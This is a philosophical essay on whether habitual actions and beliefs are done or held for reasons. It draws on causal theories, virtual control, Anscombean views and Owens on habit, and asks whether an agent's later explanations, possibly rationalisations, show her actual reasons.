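Causal theorists also face a problem. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of her partner's weight on the rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought makes her so nervous that she loses her grip. As Brewer points out, her belief and desire cause her to release him and give her a reason to do it, but she doesn't do it *for* that reason. So a belief and desire can cause an action and give the agent a reason for it without being her reason for acting.

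Di Nucci thinks such cases trouble us because the climber has lost control, and that philosophers should base their account of action on control rather than on particular mental causes. He may be right that control is necessary for action, but the climber's case doesn't show that it can replace the causal connection. We could as naturally conclude that both are necessary, as Pettit does in his own control model of action. Di Nucci also acknowledges that if guidance doesn't depend on mental states that rationalise the act, the resulting account of agency might not directly mention motivation. He thinks this can be avoided, for example by treating reasons as facts rather than states of mind. But the friend's need for help is a fact whether or not Ana acts on it, and we can't infer from guidance alone that she did.

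A defender of standby reasons could find the cause of Ana's helping in her past, as with her turning off at the station. If her habit of helping grew from caring about her friends, "because he's a friend" is at least partly true in Davidson's sense. But the habit would have the same history if she had since stopped caring about them, and in that case friendship would no longer be her reason.

Combining the past cause with the present disposition is more promising. Suppose Ana formed the habit out of friendship, and friendship would still lead her to correct it. Her helping then has the right sort of origin, and it isn't a relic of something she no longer cares about. Pollard similarly suggests, in discussing responsibility, that our habits are ours partly because we cultivated them or refrained from losing them. The combined view seems to me the most plausible version of the claim that friendship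 is Ana's reason. But its plausibility depends on adding an actual cause, so standby control wasn't enough by itself.

### Reasons for belief

The same question arises about beliefs, since someone can have good evidence for a belief and yet hold it on some other basis. Keith Lehrer argued in 1971 that believing something for a reason doesn't require the reason to cause the belief. In his example, a lawyer is defending a client accused of eight murders. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then rechecks the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves it. He sees that it is good, but the crime is so horrifying that he couldn't believe the argument's conclusion without his faith in the cards.

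Lehrer thinks the lawyer knows, because of the evidence, that his client is innocent, even though the cards are what cause and sustain his belief. Many defenders of causal accounts deny this. On their view, the lawyer has an excellent argument that he can present in court, but that argument isn't why he believes his client is innocent.

Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the example in *Reasons and Knowledge* (1981) by adding a counterfactual to a causal account. On his view, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it, or if the reason would have caused it had the actual causes been absent while the person still had both the reason and the belief. The lawyer's evidence seems to meet the second condition. If he had no faith in the cards, but still had the evidence and still believed that his client was innocent, the evidence would presumably be the cause of his belief.

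Swain's condition is weaker than virtual control. If the lawyer lost his faith in the cards, he would lose his belief despite the evidence. The evidence can satisfy Swain's condition only because we are to imagine that he keeps the belief anyway. Ana's friendship is a more reliable standby, since it would lead her to help if her habit lapsed.

The weaker condition also wrongly counts back-up reasons as reasons for which someone acts. Suppose Ana had lacked both the habit and the friendship, but had still helped with £100 on offer. The money would probably have been the cause. If we applied Swain's condition to actions, the money would then count as a reason for which she actually helps, which is the mistake we were trying to avoid. Beliefs have the same problem. A juror may think a defendant guilty only because she dislikes his tattoos, although she has also read a convincing forensic report.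 Perhaps she would have relied on the report if she had been less prejudiced, but it is not her reason for thinking him guilty.

In both the lawyer's case and the juror's, something else is already the basis of the belief. A closer parallel to habit is a belief whose original basis the person has forgotten. Ana believes that her local chemist closes at six. She must have read this on the door years ago, though she no longer remembers it, and she would change her mind if she walked past at seven and found the shop open. It seems reasonable for her to go on believing this, but it isn't obvious that she now believes it for any reason. If we accept that her belief is reasonable but not held for a reason, we can also accept Pollard's verdict on habit and say that she acts rationally, but not for a reason, when she carries her friend's boxes. But then, when she explains that she helped because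 he is a friend, her explanation is not strictly true.

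## Accounts that place the reason in the unthinking act itself

Ana's statement that she carried the boxes because he is a friend could still be strictly true if the friendship played a part while she was carrying them, even though her attention was on a film. Several philosophers hold that a reason can operate in an act the agent gives no thought to. They disagree about how, and one of them, David Owens, thinks a habitual act can make perfect sense without any reason in its favour.

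Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, describe the argument these philosophers have to resist. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic mental processes from slow ones that rely on working memory. If reasons affect what we do only through slow, conscious weighing, and habits depend only on fast processes, then no habitual act is done for a reason.

### Causes without deliberation

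In 2012, Arpaly and Schroeder argued that since conscious deliberation can't always come first, people must have some other way of acting for reasons, and that once we admit this, we should expect to find it everywhere. On their view, someone acts for a reason when her attitudes cause the act in virtue of the rational relation between their contents and the act. Suppose Ana wants her friend's move to go well and believes that carrying boxes will help. Together, these attitudes make carrying boxes sensible. If they cause her to carry the boxes in virtue of that relation, her friend's need is her reason, whatever she is thinking about.

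The words "in virtue of" exclude cases like Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of the other man makes him so nervous that he loses his grip. Schlosser's *Bending it Like Beckham* defends a related solution, which assumes that mental states have their effects in virtue of their contents. But the content of the climber's thought is exactly what unnerves him, so the relation between the content and the act matters too. If he had believed that he could free himself only by cutting the rope, the thought would have been just as horrible and he would still have lost his grip. Ana's movements, by contrast, depend on what she believes would help. If she learned that the boxes were already in the van and only the sofa was left, she would lift the sofa.

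This theory easily handles the £100 case. Ana would have helped for the money, but on Saturday her wish for it isn't causing anything, so it isn't her reason. In Frankfurt's example of the coasting driver, gravity moves the car, but something about the driver may explain why his foot stays off the pedals. If his wish to save petrol keeps it off them, then that wish, rather than his readiness to brake at a bend, gives him his reason for coasting.

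Arpaly and Schroeder's later book, *In Praise of Desire*, applies the theory to Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers while believing that Jim is another person's property. As Richard Holton explains in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think Huck deserves praise because he acts on a desire that everyone be treated with respect. If he had acted only on a desire never to hand over a friend, he would have done the same thing for a different reason and wouldn't deserve praise. So on their view an agent's reason depends on which desire produced the act, even if he would describe the act differently.

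Kalis and Ometto ask what entitles a causal theorist to assume that unconscious attitudes are present in just the cases where the theory needs them. Arpaly and Schroeder have an answer, because they identify a desire with the workings of the brain's reward system rather than with whatever moves someone to act. In principle, then, one could find out whether Ana cares about her friend's move without watching her carry boxes. Holton thinks the neuroscience is too uncertain to support this, and suggests that some desires may come from judgements about what would be best rather than from the reward system.

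Even if the desire exists, it might not be what produces the action. Kalis and Ometto cite a study by Ji and Wood (2007) in which past behaviour predicted the actions of people with strong habits better than their stated intentions did. This is what we would expect if familiar situations set off strong habits without the person's desires playing any part, but it isn't decisive, because a stated intention may be a poor guide to a standing desire.

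Arpaly and Schroeder contrast habit with desire when they discuss addiction. They suggest that we partly excuse addicts because habit drives much of their behaviour, so they want the drug less than their conduct implies. But if habit can take people further than their desires would, then on this theory some habitual behaviour isn't done for a reason. Holton doubts that habit is an excuse, since cruelty doesn't seem more excusable once it has become habitual. This may be because habitual cruelty still expresses the desire behind it. That would weaken Arpaly and Schroeder's account of addiction, but it would help them argue that Ana's habitual helping expresses her friendship.

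### Abilities at work

Peter Railton's 2009 essay "Practical Competence and Fluent Agency" starts from highly skilled people, such as jazz improvisers and basketball players. Such a person doesn't deliberate about each move and may have no idea which considerations are affecting her, but Railton still thinks that she is "exercising agency in a pure form". According to Kalis and Ometto, he requires the process behind her behaviour to be suited to respond to a consideration as such, and to express her identity or values even when other interests compete with them.

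Susanne Mantel's *Determined by Reasons* (2018) argues that acting for a normative reason manifests an ability, or competence, with three parts: registering the relevant fact, being moved by it to do what it favours, and doing it. Pete registers that rain is coming, this inclines him to take his umbrella, and he picks it up. He can do all of this while thinking about lunch. Mantel draws on Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge, which compares a true belief to a good shot. An archer deserves credit for hitting the target through skill, but not if a gust of wind happens to correct a bad aim. The climber's trembling hands likewise manifest no ability to act on reasons.

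Ana can also respond to an offer of £100, but she isn't using that ability on Saturday, just as a bilingual person speaking French isn't using her English.

The coasting driver is a harder case, since he isn't doing anything. But people can exercise an ability by keeping still. A goalkeeper who sees that a shot is going wide lets it go, and her standing still is skilful. If she had been looking at the crowd, she would have stood just as still, without any skill. Likewise, a driver who is watching his speed exercises his ability all the way down the hill, whereas one who is daydreaming, but would come to his senses at the first bend, merely has it. Both may meet Frankfurt's condition of being prepared and able to intervene. To show that the first driver is coasting *to save petrol*, though, we would have to show that he is exercising an ability to respond to that reason in particular, and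 not just keeping an eye on the road.

Railton's phrase "as such" creates a difficulty, because someone can respond to a reason without responding to it *as* a reason. In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein imagines someone with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm and bolts. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and it causes him to leave, but he is only panicking.

In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh holds that the person must also represent the consideration as a normative reason, and that this must explain his response in the right way. Ana could meet this condition while thinking about a film only if she can represent something as a reason without attending to it. Kieran Setiya takes a less demanding view, on which a man who runs from his burning house, leaving his family inside, can admit that the danger did not justify running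 and still say that it was his reason. Silverstein objects that Setiya does not explain why those who can act for reasons are also those whom it makes sense to criticise for acting on bad ones.

Silverstein prefers an idea of David Velleman's. Someone who has never heard of Superman can have thoughts about him by thinking about Clark Kent. Similarly, Ana might respond to what makes her friend's need a reason without thinking of the need as a reason. But just as Clark Kent has to *be* Superman, the feature she responds to has to be the reason's justifying force, not just something that always accompanies it. Velleman's idea therefore works only if we can describe what it is to be a reason without mentioning reasons, and many philosophers think this is impossible.

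A competence theorist might say that Pete's ability as a whole responds to the force of his reason, because he takes an umbrella when rain makes that sensible and leaves it otherwise. On this view, no particular state of his has to represent that force. Silverstein rejects views on which justifying force influences people directly, since people also act for bad reasons, which have no such force. Mantel can partly avoid this objection because her account covers only acting for good reasons. But Singh describes Alice, who wrongly and unreasonably believes that she is having an allergic reaction and takes medication. She has acted for a reason, though no fact counted in favour of what she did. We could say that she used the same ability and it misfired, but we would then need to explain why the man who panicked at the alarm wasn't using it too.

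### Considerations built into the mind

People often judge that something is wrong without bringing any principle to mind. In "Morphological Rationalism and the Psychology of Moral Judgment" (2007), Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that a principle may still explain the judgement, even if it isn't an unconscious thought. It can be part of the standing organisation of the mind, so that the person moves from what she sees to what she judges much as she would if she had consulted the principle. They call information that a mind has in this way morphological content.

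A coin-sorting machine contains no list of diameters, but the widths of its slots determine where each coin goes. The slots affect every coin, unlike Pettit's posts, which touch the ball only if it strays. By analogy, a consideration that nobody represents at the time can shape an act even when nothing needs correcting.

Extending this from judgements to actions takes a further step, but it fits Ana's case well. When a friend asks for help, the request strikes her as one to grant, though the same request from a stranger wouldn't. Her friendship affects how the request strikes her without her having to think about it. If the £100 made no difference to how it struck her, the money wasn't her reason. The coasting driver doesn't brake because he feels that his speed is fine, and what he knows about the hill shapes that feeling. His reason for coasting in the first place would have to shape his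 behaviour in a similar way.

It is hard to say which considerations are built in. Suppose that all Ana's friends would be disappointed if she refused them, and that no stranger would mind. Her willingness to help friends then fits "he is a friend" and "he would be disappointed" equally well. To separate them, we would have to ask what she would do for a friend who wouldn't mind, which is the kind of counterfactual that virtual control relies on. Information also isn't built in just because it is stored somewhere in the mind. Bob knew the mathematics he needed for his puzzle, but it didn't shape his attempts to solve it.

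### The point of the action

Kalis and Ometto think causal theorists look for the reason in the wrong place. To exclude the climber, causal theorists usually require that his attitudes work through practical reasoning, that he represent his means to his end, or that he endorse his attitudes as reasons. But Railton says that people acting from habit don't deliberate or choose their reasons. Kalis and Ometto argue that causal theorists can therefore distinguish reasons from mere causes only by using the features that they say habit lacks. This is a fair complaint about Railton's requirement that the process be "of the right kind", but it is less fair to Arpaly and Schroeder, who exclude the climber without requiring consciousness or deliberation.

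Kalis and Ometto's alternative comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). On her view, an action is intentional when it makes sense to ask the agent why she is doing it, and she knows the answer without having to observe herself. The question doesn't apply to someone who is leaning on a doorbell without realising it. A cook reaching for an onion, by contrast, can answer that she is getting the onion to chop it, chopping it to make risotto, and making risotto for Christmas dinner. This order of means and ends makes her reaching an intentional action, and her knowledge of it lasts as long as she is cooking. If she needs a second onion, she reaches for one without a fresh thought and still knows why.

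Kalis and Ometto hold that practical reasoning is this awareness of means and ends, not an event before the action. The awareness doesn't have to occupy the agent's attention, since everyone knows many things they aren't thinking about. Ana can therefore know that she is carrying boxes to help her friend while her mind is on a film. She isn't carrying them to earn £100, so the money isn't her reason. The account also explains the coasting driver's case. Coasting to save petrol has a different point from coasting to enjoy the quiet, and he knows which he is doing even though gravity moves the car.

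This means a habitual act can be a mistake and still be done for a reason. A woman who runs every morning at nine hurts her knee and decides to stop. The next morning she reaches for her running shoes as usual. If she could say, as she reached for them, that she wanted to go running, then Kalis and Ometto think she did so for that reason. The injury was a signal she missed, and it had no control over her at that moment. They treat the Soviet soldiers on their secret mission the same way, so whether the soldiers marched in formation for a reason depends on whether they could have said why while they were marching.

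Being able to answer may be too easy a test, since Bob could also have stated his piece of mathematics if anyone had asked. Kalis and Ometto would reply that Bob's knowledge played no part in what he was doing, whereas the cook's knowledge guides her hands as she cooks. They accept that this guidance is a kind of causation, though not causation by an earlier mental event. But our evidence for it is that she reaches for another onion when she needs one and stops when she has enough, and an advocate of virtual control or of a causal theory would cite the same evidence.

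A more serious objection is that agents also have non-observational knowledge of side effects they expect but do not intend (Paul 2011). Paul argues that Anscombe's followers have trouble excluding these side effects from what the agent does intentionally, and that the causal theory does not. Suppose that Ana's friend is going to pay every helper £100, whether they want it or not. Ana knows that by carrying boxes she is helping him, tiring her arms and earning money. Kalis and Ometto can reply that only helping him is her end. But she knows that carrying boxes both helps him and earns her money, and Davidson asked what makes one of these the reason she acts on.

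Kalis and Ometto answer that her action has the order of means and ends that she takes it to have. They accept that she therefore can't be mistaken about that order, although she can be wrong about many other causes of her behaviour. So if she sincerely takes herself to be helping a friend, nobody could discover that she was really carrying the boxes for the money. This is a serious drawback of ruling out the £100 as her reason in this way. *Reasons and Action Explanation* also argues that the problem of how an agent is guided by her reasons threatens every theory of action, so Anscombe's followers can't claim that only causal theories have difficulties here.

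### Habit without a reason for the act

The accounts so far all try to find a reason in the habitual act, but Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, thinks there needn't be one. His character Chris arrives at a beach where almost everyone is naked. He isn't embarrassed about his body and sees no reason to keep his swimming trunks on, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps them on. Sarah meets an author who asks what she thought of a chapter she disliked. Telling him the truth will hurt him, won't improve the book and may damage her career. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him she had some reservations. Both choose what to do without considering the reasons for it, and Owens thinks what they do is plainly intentional.

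He contrasts habits with policies. A man who decides to run every day because it will add five years to his life, and then learns that running is likely to give him a seizure, can't make sense of running just by saying that it is his policy, because the reason the policy depended on has gone. But someone can get into the habit of a daily walk by walking on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. There was never a single reason behind the habit, so losing one needn't undermine it.

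Owens requires the agent to have acquired the habit by repeatedly choosing to act that way, which usually rules out nail-biting. A value judgement must also control the habit. Sarah tells the truth intentionally from habit provided that she *wouldn't* let the habit stop her deliberating if she judged that truthfulness was no virtue. She need not make any judgement about truthfulness at the time, or ever have made one. This is very close to virtual control, except that her view of the habit is on standby, rather than a consideration about this particular act. The habit also gives way when the stakes are high enough. A truthful person won't consider lying to win a promotion, but may start to deliberate if telling the truth would help a murderer.

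On this view, a driver who has often chosen to coast down the hill can do so freely from habit without having a reason to coast today. If Ana helps purely from habit, neither the friendship nor the £100 has to be her reason. Owens agrees with Pollard that an act can be the agent's own without being done for a reason. But then "because he's a friend" no longer gives the consideration she acted on. At most it describes her habit, as if she had said "that's how I treat my friends".

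Owens doesn't need to say this about every habit. He thinks kindness differs from truthfulness because the good of helping someone can make sense of helping them, so Ana's case may be more ordinary than Sarah's. Pete's certainly is, since nobody values taking umbrellas for its own sake. Owens allows that an act can also be intentional because it is sensitive to whether the agent sees anything desirable about *that act*. That fits Pete, but this sensitivity might again mean only that he would leave the umbrella behind if he saw no point in taking it.

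### Believing for a reason

Philosophers have developed similar rival accounts of what it is to believe something for a reason. *Basing as Conjuring* (2015) describes a woman who has two independent reasons to believe that a dog is a Chinese Crested, but she may believe it for only one of them. In "The Problem of the Basing Relation" (2013), Ian Evans proposes that a belief is based on a mental state if the believer is disposed to revise the belief when she loses that state. John Turri's "Believing for a Reason" (2011) requires that the reason cause the belief in a way that manifests the person's cognitive traits.

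Both proposals correctly imply that the juror who dislikes the defendant's tattoos doesn't believe him guilty because of the forensic report. She would still think him guilty if she forgot the report, and the report isn't causing her to think so. Both proposals also count against Lehrer's claim that the lawyer who trusts his tarot cards believes in his client's innocence because of the evidence.

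Evans's and Turri's accounts can give different results when someone believes something for two reasons at once. Suppose the woman believes that the dog is a Chinese Crested both because its owner told her so and because it matches a photograph. If she forgot either reason she would keep her belief, so Evans's test, applied simply, implies that neither is a basis for it. He could say that each reason hides her disposition to give up the belief on losing the other, as packing hides the fragility of a glass. But someone could then say that the juror's prejudice hides her disposition to change her mind if she lost the report, so we would need another way to tell which dispositions are really there. Turri can say that the photograph and the owner's word are both causes, though he then has to explain what it is for a cause to manifest a cognitive trait.

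Evans's proposal resembles the condition that Ana would have stopped acting from habit if the friendship had been missing and she had noticed. But that condition requires only that her habit would have stopped, not that she would have stopped helping. Evans's proposal might similarly be improved by requiring only that losing a reason would make the believer reopen the question, even if she then reached the same answer.

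### Whether these accounts exclude virtual control

If friendship is already guiding Ana as she carries the boxes, it isn't on standby, but her self-interest still can be. Pettit's main claim was that self-interest stands behind the ordinary considerations that move people, and these rival accounts help to explain how such considerations could move someone who isn't thinking about them. These accounts conflict with virtual control only when it is used to explain how the rain could be Pete's reason for taking his umbrella.

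Suppose that seeing a dark sky makes Pete reach for his umbrella, and that he never touches it on bright mornings. His neighbour Rosa reaches for hers every morning as she passes the coat stand, but puts it back if she notices that the sky is clear. They carry umbrellas on the same days. The prospect of rain controls what both of them do, but on a dark morning it helps cause only Pete to reach for his umbrella. If neither could see the sky, Pete would leave without an umbrella and Rosa would take hers.

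Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Pete takes his umbrella because it looks like rain, but they could not say this of Rosa's reaching, since the clouds caused nothing in it. Railton and Mantel could include Rosa if she is keeping an eye on the sky, like the goalkeeper who lets a ball go wide. Kalis and Ometto would treat Pete and Rosa alike, as long as both know that they are taking an umbrella to stay dry. It seems natural to say that Rosa is carrying an umbrella because it looks like rain, since she would otherwise have put it back, but less natural to say that she reached for it for that reason.

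Pete's case also shows how virtual control could help its rivals. The dark sky set off his habit, but something can set off a habit without being a reason. Sitting in a cinema makes some people eat popcorn, but it isn't their reason for eating it. Pete differs from them in how he would respond to other facts. If he knew he would be indoors all day, he would leave the umbrella behind, whereas habitual popcorn eaters go on eating even when the popcorn is stale. So the readiness to correct a habit may be part of what makes a cause "the right kind" of cause, as Railton requires. The cause, in turn, supplies the connection with this particular act that a standby consideration lacks. On this combined view, the look of the sky is Pete's reason because it moved him and would have stopped moving him if taking an umbrella had been pointless. The view is plausible for Pete and probably for Ana, whose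 habit responds to friends and not to strangers. It doesn't make the rain Rosa's reason for reaching, and including her would require defending virtual control without an actual cause.

The rivals differ as follows:

| Account | What makes the reason operative | The coasting driver | Ana's £100 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Attitudes cause the act because they make it rational | Has a reason if a desire keeps his foot off the pedals | Wanting it caused nothing | Behaviour driven purely by habit isn't done for a reason |
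| Railton and Mantel | The act manifests an ability to respond to the reason | Exercises the ability only if he is keeping watch | She isn't using her ability to respond to it | Hard to say what responding to a reason *as* a reason involves |
| Horgan and Timmons, extended to action | The mind's standing organisation shapes the response | What he knows about the hill shapes his sense that all is well | It didn't affect how the request struck her | Unclear which considerations are built in |
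| Kalis and Ometto | The agent knows the act as a means to her end | Knows what he is coasting for | Earning it isn't her end | She can't be wrong about her own means and ends |
| Owens | The act needs no reason if it comes from a chosen habit she wouldn't disown | Can coast freely from habit | Neither the money nor the friendship has to be her reason | "He's a friend" may not state a reason for the act |

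## What an agent's answer after the fact can show

The day after the move, someone asks Ana why she spent Saturday carrying boxes. "He's a friend," she says. She was thinking about a film while she carried them, so she can't be remembering a thought about the friendship. But her answer may be evidence of what controlled her. If the friendship was on standby, she was disposed to think of it when something went wrong, and the question may have triggered that disposition.

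### The argument for asking

The reasoning has five premises:

1. A standby consideration controlled the act if the agent would have invoked it had her habit gone wrong.
2. What she would have invoked then is what she would have cited if someone had asked her at the time.
3. Her dispositions haven't changed since.
4. The question brings out an answer she was already disposed to give, and doesn't create one.
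5. She says what comes to mind, not what will satisfy the listener.

It follows that the consideration she cites is one that controlled the act.

The first premise is close to Pettit's account but omits the requirement that Ana also act on the consideration once she has invoked it. If she had realised halfway through that the man was no longer a friend and had carried on just as contentedly, the friendship would have had little control over what she did.

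The second premise is the weakest because a question and an alarm are different triggers. Bob could have stated the mathematics he needed if anyone had asked, yet it didn't occur to him when he got stuck. Similarly, Ana might say "he's a friend" whenever someone asks, although the state of the friendship would never occur to her while she was carrying boxes.

The premise can also fail when an agent's answer leaves out a consideration that guides her. A risk to her job would have stopped Ana at once, but she won't mention her job when someone asks why she helped. Pettit expects such omissions. He suggests, for example, that people who put up with an oppressive state don't usually justify doing so by saying that they can leave the resistance to others. If their usual justifications failed, that thought would still keep them from acting, but asking them why they don't resist would not reveal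 it.

The question to ask Ana about vetoes is what would have stopped her. It is closer to the definition of virtual control, but to answer it she has to predict what she would have done in a situation she wasn't in, and she may overestimate how much she would put up with for a friend.

The third premise depends on how long one waits to ask and what happens in the meantime. If Ana hears on Sunday morning that her friend has been lying about her, she may say that afternoon that she acted only for the £100. Or spending the day together may have made her fonder of him, and she may cite a friendship that mattered less to her on Saturday.

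The fourth premise fails if Ana makes up her reason when someone asks for it. Doris (2018) points out in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* that people can comfortably admit not knowing who the 23rd American president was, but find it awkward to have no reasons to give for their moral or political convictions. He suspects that people seldom lack an explanation for what they did intentionally. If nearly everyone produces an answer, the mere fact that Ana has one is weak evidence that she had that reason before she was asked.

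Pressing Ana for more can make this worse. Hieronymi argues in *Reasoning First* (2019) that when someone believes an explanation of why a consideration is a reason, that explanation typically becomes part of her reason for acting. Suppose the questioner asks why friendship should count for so much, and Ana decides it's because friends help each other. Next time she may help partly to get help back, though that was no part of her reason on Saturday.

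The fifth premise is doubtful because friendship is a more attractive answer than money. Suppose 100 people help friends move house, all from habit. Friendship controls 60 of them, and the prospect of payment controls the other 40. Of the 60, 57 say they did it out of friendship and three say they did it for the money. Of the 40, 20 say money and 20 say friendship. Then 77 people cite friendship, and 57 of them, or 74 per cent, are right. That is only modestly better than the 60 per cent we would have guessed without asking. Of the 23 who cite money, 20 are right, or 87 per cent. An unflattering answer is better evidence because fewer people would give it falsely.

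Ana's answer is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that friendship controlled her. The more readily she would have given the same answer if it hadn't, the weaker that evidence is.

### Three things an answer can be

When Ana answers "Because he's a friend," she may be reporting what produced her act, stating the reason she would have invoked, or agreeing to be held to that reason in future.

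Suppose Ana's mother never refused anyone, and Ana picked up the habit of saying yes by copying her. The friendship then did not cause her to go on Saturday or to keep carrying once she was there. But it was on standby, because if her habit had lapsed, she would have gone because he is a friend. Her answer is therefore wrong about why she acted, although it correctly states the reason she would have invoked if the habit had failed.

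A commitment isn't true or false in the same way. Ana keeps hers if she treats friendship as a reason from now on and accepts that her friend may complain when she lets him down. She can make this commitment sincerely even if she went on Saturday because she dreaded disappointing him.

People rarely say which of these they mean, and they may not know. A friend deciding whether to ask Ana again cares more about what she would invoke, and what she will stand by, than about what happened in her head on Saturday, while a psychologist studying the causes of helping wants the report. Confabulation is by definition a failure of the report, so experiments that find it don't by themselves show that people are wrong about what would have changed their minds.

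### Anscombe and Hieronymi on asking why

When Anscombe asks "Why?" in *Intention*, she is asking for an agent's reason for acting, which is easy to confuse with the cause of the movement. She considers someone who knocks a cup off a table and explains that he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He may have correctly named the cause, but he hasn't given a reason. Her question would still apply if he had knocked the cup off for no particular reason, just as the question of how much money is in someone's pocket still applies when the answer is "none".

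Anscombe allows "no particular reason" as an answer, which lets Ana answer honestly instead of inventing a reason. A questioner who wants reliable answers should make that reply easy to give.

Anscombe is concerned with what an agent knows while she is acting. If someone had asked Ana as she lifted a box, she would still have been doing the task. By Sunday she has to remember what she was doing it for, or work it out. So even if Anscombe's followers are right that an agent can't be mistaken about the point of what she is doing, their claim covers only answers she gives at the time.

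Hieronymi discusses the view that someone who asks "Why did she?" is asking for the agent's own viewpoint. Jae leaves a shop because she thinks it is closing, but it isn't. One can ask how she came to leave, much as one asks how a computer came to crash, and the answer has to cite facts, such as what Jae believed. One can also ask why, from Jae's point of view, she should leave. The answer is then that the shop is closing, even though this is false.

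Hieronymi thinks that in ordinary life we are often more interested in the agent's viewpoint. But she accepts Davidson's complaint that a good answer from Jae's point of view may have played no part in why Jae left.

Her own proposal, in the 2011 paper, combines the two questions. Someone who acts for reasons takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out the intention. We explain how Jae came to leave by saying that she settled her own question of whether to leave on the ground that the shop was closing. She may have settled it only implicitly, and she needn't also have believed that the closing was a conclusive reason, because taking it to settle the question means treating it as one.

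On this account, Ana's answer is right if it names the consideration on which she settled whether to help. It isn't clear that she settled anything on Saturday. Perhaps saying yes to a friend without hesitation implicitly settles the question. In that case her answer is a true report, though Hieronymi leaves open whether it is a causal one. But if Ana began helping out of habit before the question arose, she may be settling it for the first time on Sunday, when someone asks her. Her answer would then be her verdict on having helped, not a report of what she acted on at the time.

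We can't use Hieronymi's proposal to choose between these, because she deliberately doesn't explain what it is to take a consideration to settle a question. She compares the proposal to saying that someone won a match by scoring more points than her opponent. That statement is true, and any fuller explanation of the win has to be consistent with it, but it doesn't explain how she won.

### Living up to an answer

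Even if Ana's answer is a poor guide to what happened on Saturday, it may affect what she does next. In "The Hard Problem of Responsibility" (2015), Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that people's capacity to respond to reasons depends partly on their sensitivity to what others expect of them. Other people sometimes see the relevant reasons more clearly than the agent does. An assessor who hasn't noticed that all her favourite applicants have Swedish names may notice when a colleague asks her to explain her choices, or when she imagines being asked.

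This complicates the earlier point that the control would depend on Pete's wife if he would think of his broken umbrella only when she mentioned it. If *expecting* her to ask makes him check the umbrella, he will check it even when she is away. Being answerable to someone can thus give a person an alarm he didn't have before.

The more effectively Ana's friends hold her to her answer, "he's a friend", the less we can learn from her later behaviour about why she helped on Saturday. Her later behaviour also depends a good deal on whom she answers to, since friends who thought it foolish to work unpaid would push her the other way.

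Doris concedes more inaccuracy in people's answers. He starts from the finding that a candidate may gain several percentage points from being listed first on a ballot. Hardly anyone would defend a vote by citing the list order. So some voters who cite a candidate's policies must have chosen that candidate because of the list order, and we can't tell which ones. Doris calls such a cause a defeater, meaning that the person wouldn't accept it as a reason if she knew about it. If we can never rule out defeaters, it seems that we are never justified in holding anyone responsible.

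Doris replies that responsibility doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. It requires that an act express the agent's values, which are fairly stable desires that she treats as decisive in her plans and would be willing to cite to defend those plans. She can have such values without realising it. Someone who speaks out of cruelty while thinking he is only being honest may still be acting on what matters to him, and we can blame him for it.

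On Doris's "dialogic" theory, people come to direct their lives partly by talking about them. They exchange what he calls rationalisations, which are accounts that present their behaviour as sensible, though he doesn't mean the word to imply bad faith. A woman who thinks of herself as someone who keeps her promises may keep more of them as a result, even if she isn't especially dutiful, so a false account can still help her do what she values.

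Doris says that a rationalisation mainly has to be acceptable to the people one is talking to, and that accuracy isn't the central requirement. But he judges what people value by looking for a pattern in what they think, say and do over time, much as a doctor takes a patient's history. Other people may see the pattern first, as when a friend notices that you are often miserable after a day at your dream job. What Ana says on Sunday is then one symptom among many of what she cares about, so a flattering story that she and her friends agree on without checking wouldn't be enough to establish what she values.

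Jesse Summers also defends sincere rationalisation in "Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc" (2017), even when it is wrong about why the person acted. One benefit, he argues, is that giving reasons pushes people to be consistent, which helps them work out which reasons are good to act on. If Ana says she helped someone because he is a friend, she can be asked why she didn't help another friend last month. She may realise that she should have. But she may find it easier to invent a difference between the two friends, so the benefit depends on whether anyone would challenge a poor excuse.

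Fiery Cushman goes further in "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020), arguing that habits, instincts and social norms carry useful information that isn't available to a person's reasoning. When someone constructs beliefs and desires that would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them, he says, she puts some of that information into a form she can reason with.

Suppose Ana slipped several times as a child on the path behind the station and formed a habit of avoiding it. She has since forgotten the falls. When a visitor asks why she avoids the path, she says that it gets slippery. She hadn't believed this before he asked, so it wasn't why she avoided the path. But it's true, and now she can warn him. Cushman calls such a rationalisation a useful fiction. Its usefulness depends on where the habit came from, though. If she had avoided the path because a bully used to wait there, the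 same answer would have given both her and the visitor a false belief.

Several of Cushman's critics dispute what rationalisation is for, or how common it is. Jake Quilty-Dunn (2020) argues that its function is to protect people's picture of themselves as competent and moral, not to pass information from one mental process to another. If he is right, Ana's mistakes about herself will tend to be flattering. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer (2020) argue that people reason all the time and rationalise only rarely, mostly about choices between similar options. That would be a reason to trust the explanations of people who weighed up their options before acting, since they have some reasoning to report, but it would give less support to Ana's, because she didn't weigh up anything.

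Virtual control suggests a different reply to Cushman, who holds that people who act from habit construct the beliefs and desires they cite afterward. If the friendship was on standby, Ana already cared about her friend and believed that carrying boxes would help him. She would be making up only the role that this concern and belief played in producing the act.

### Testing an answer

The most direct test is to look at what Ana does when the reason she gave is absent. Suppose that over the past few years 40 people asked her for help with a move, ten in each of these groups:

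| Who asked | Offered £100 | Offered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | Helped 9 of 10 | Helped 9 of 10 |
| Acquaintances | Helped 3 of 10 | Helped 1 of 10 |

This record supports her answer. She helps six more friends than acquaintances when there is money on offer, and eight more when there isn't. Offering money doesn't change the number of friends she helps, and raises the number of acquaintances by two.

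A record of whom Ana helped can still mislead. The £100 gave her a back-up reason, so she would have helped this man even without the friendship, but only after stopping to think. It therefore helps to know how quickly she agreed each time. If she said yes to friends immediately but made the three paying acquaintances wait a day, that is further evidence that her habit depends on friendship.

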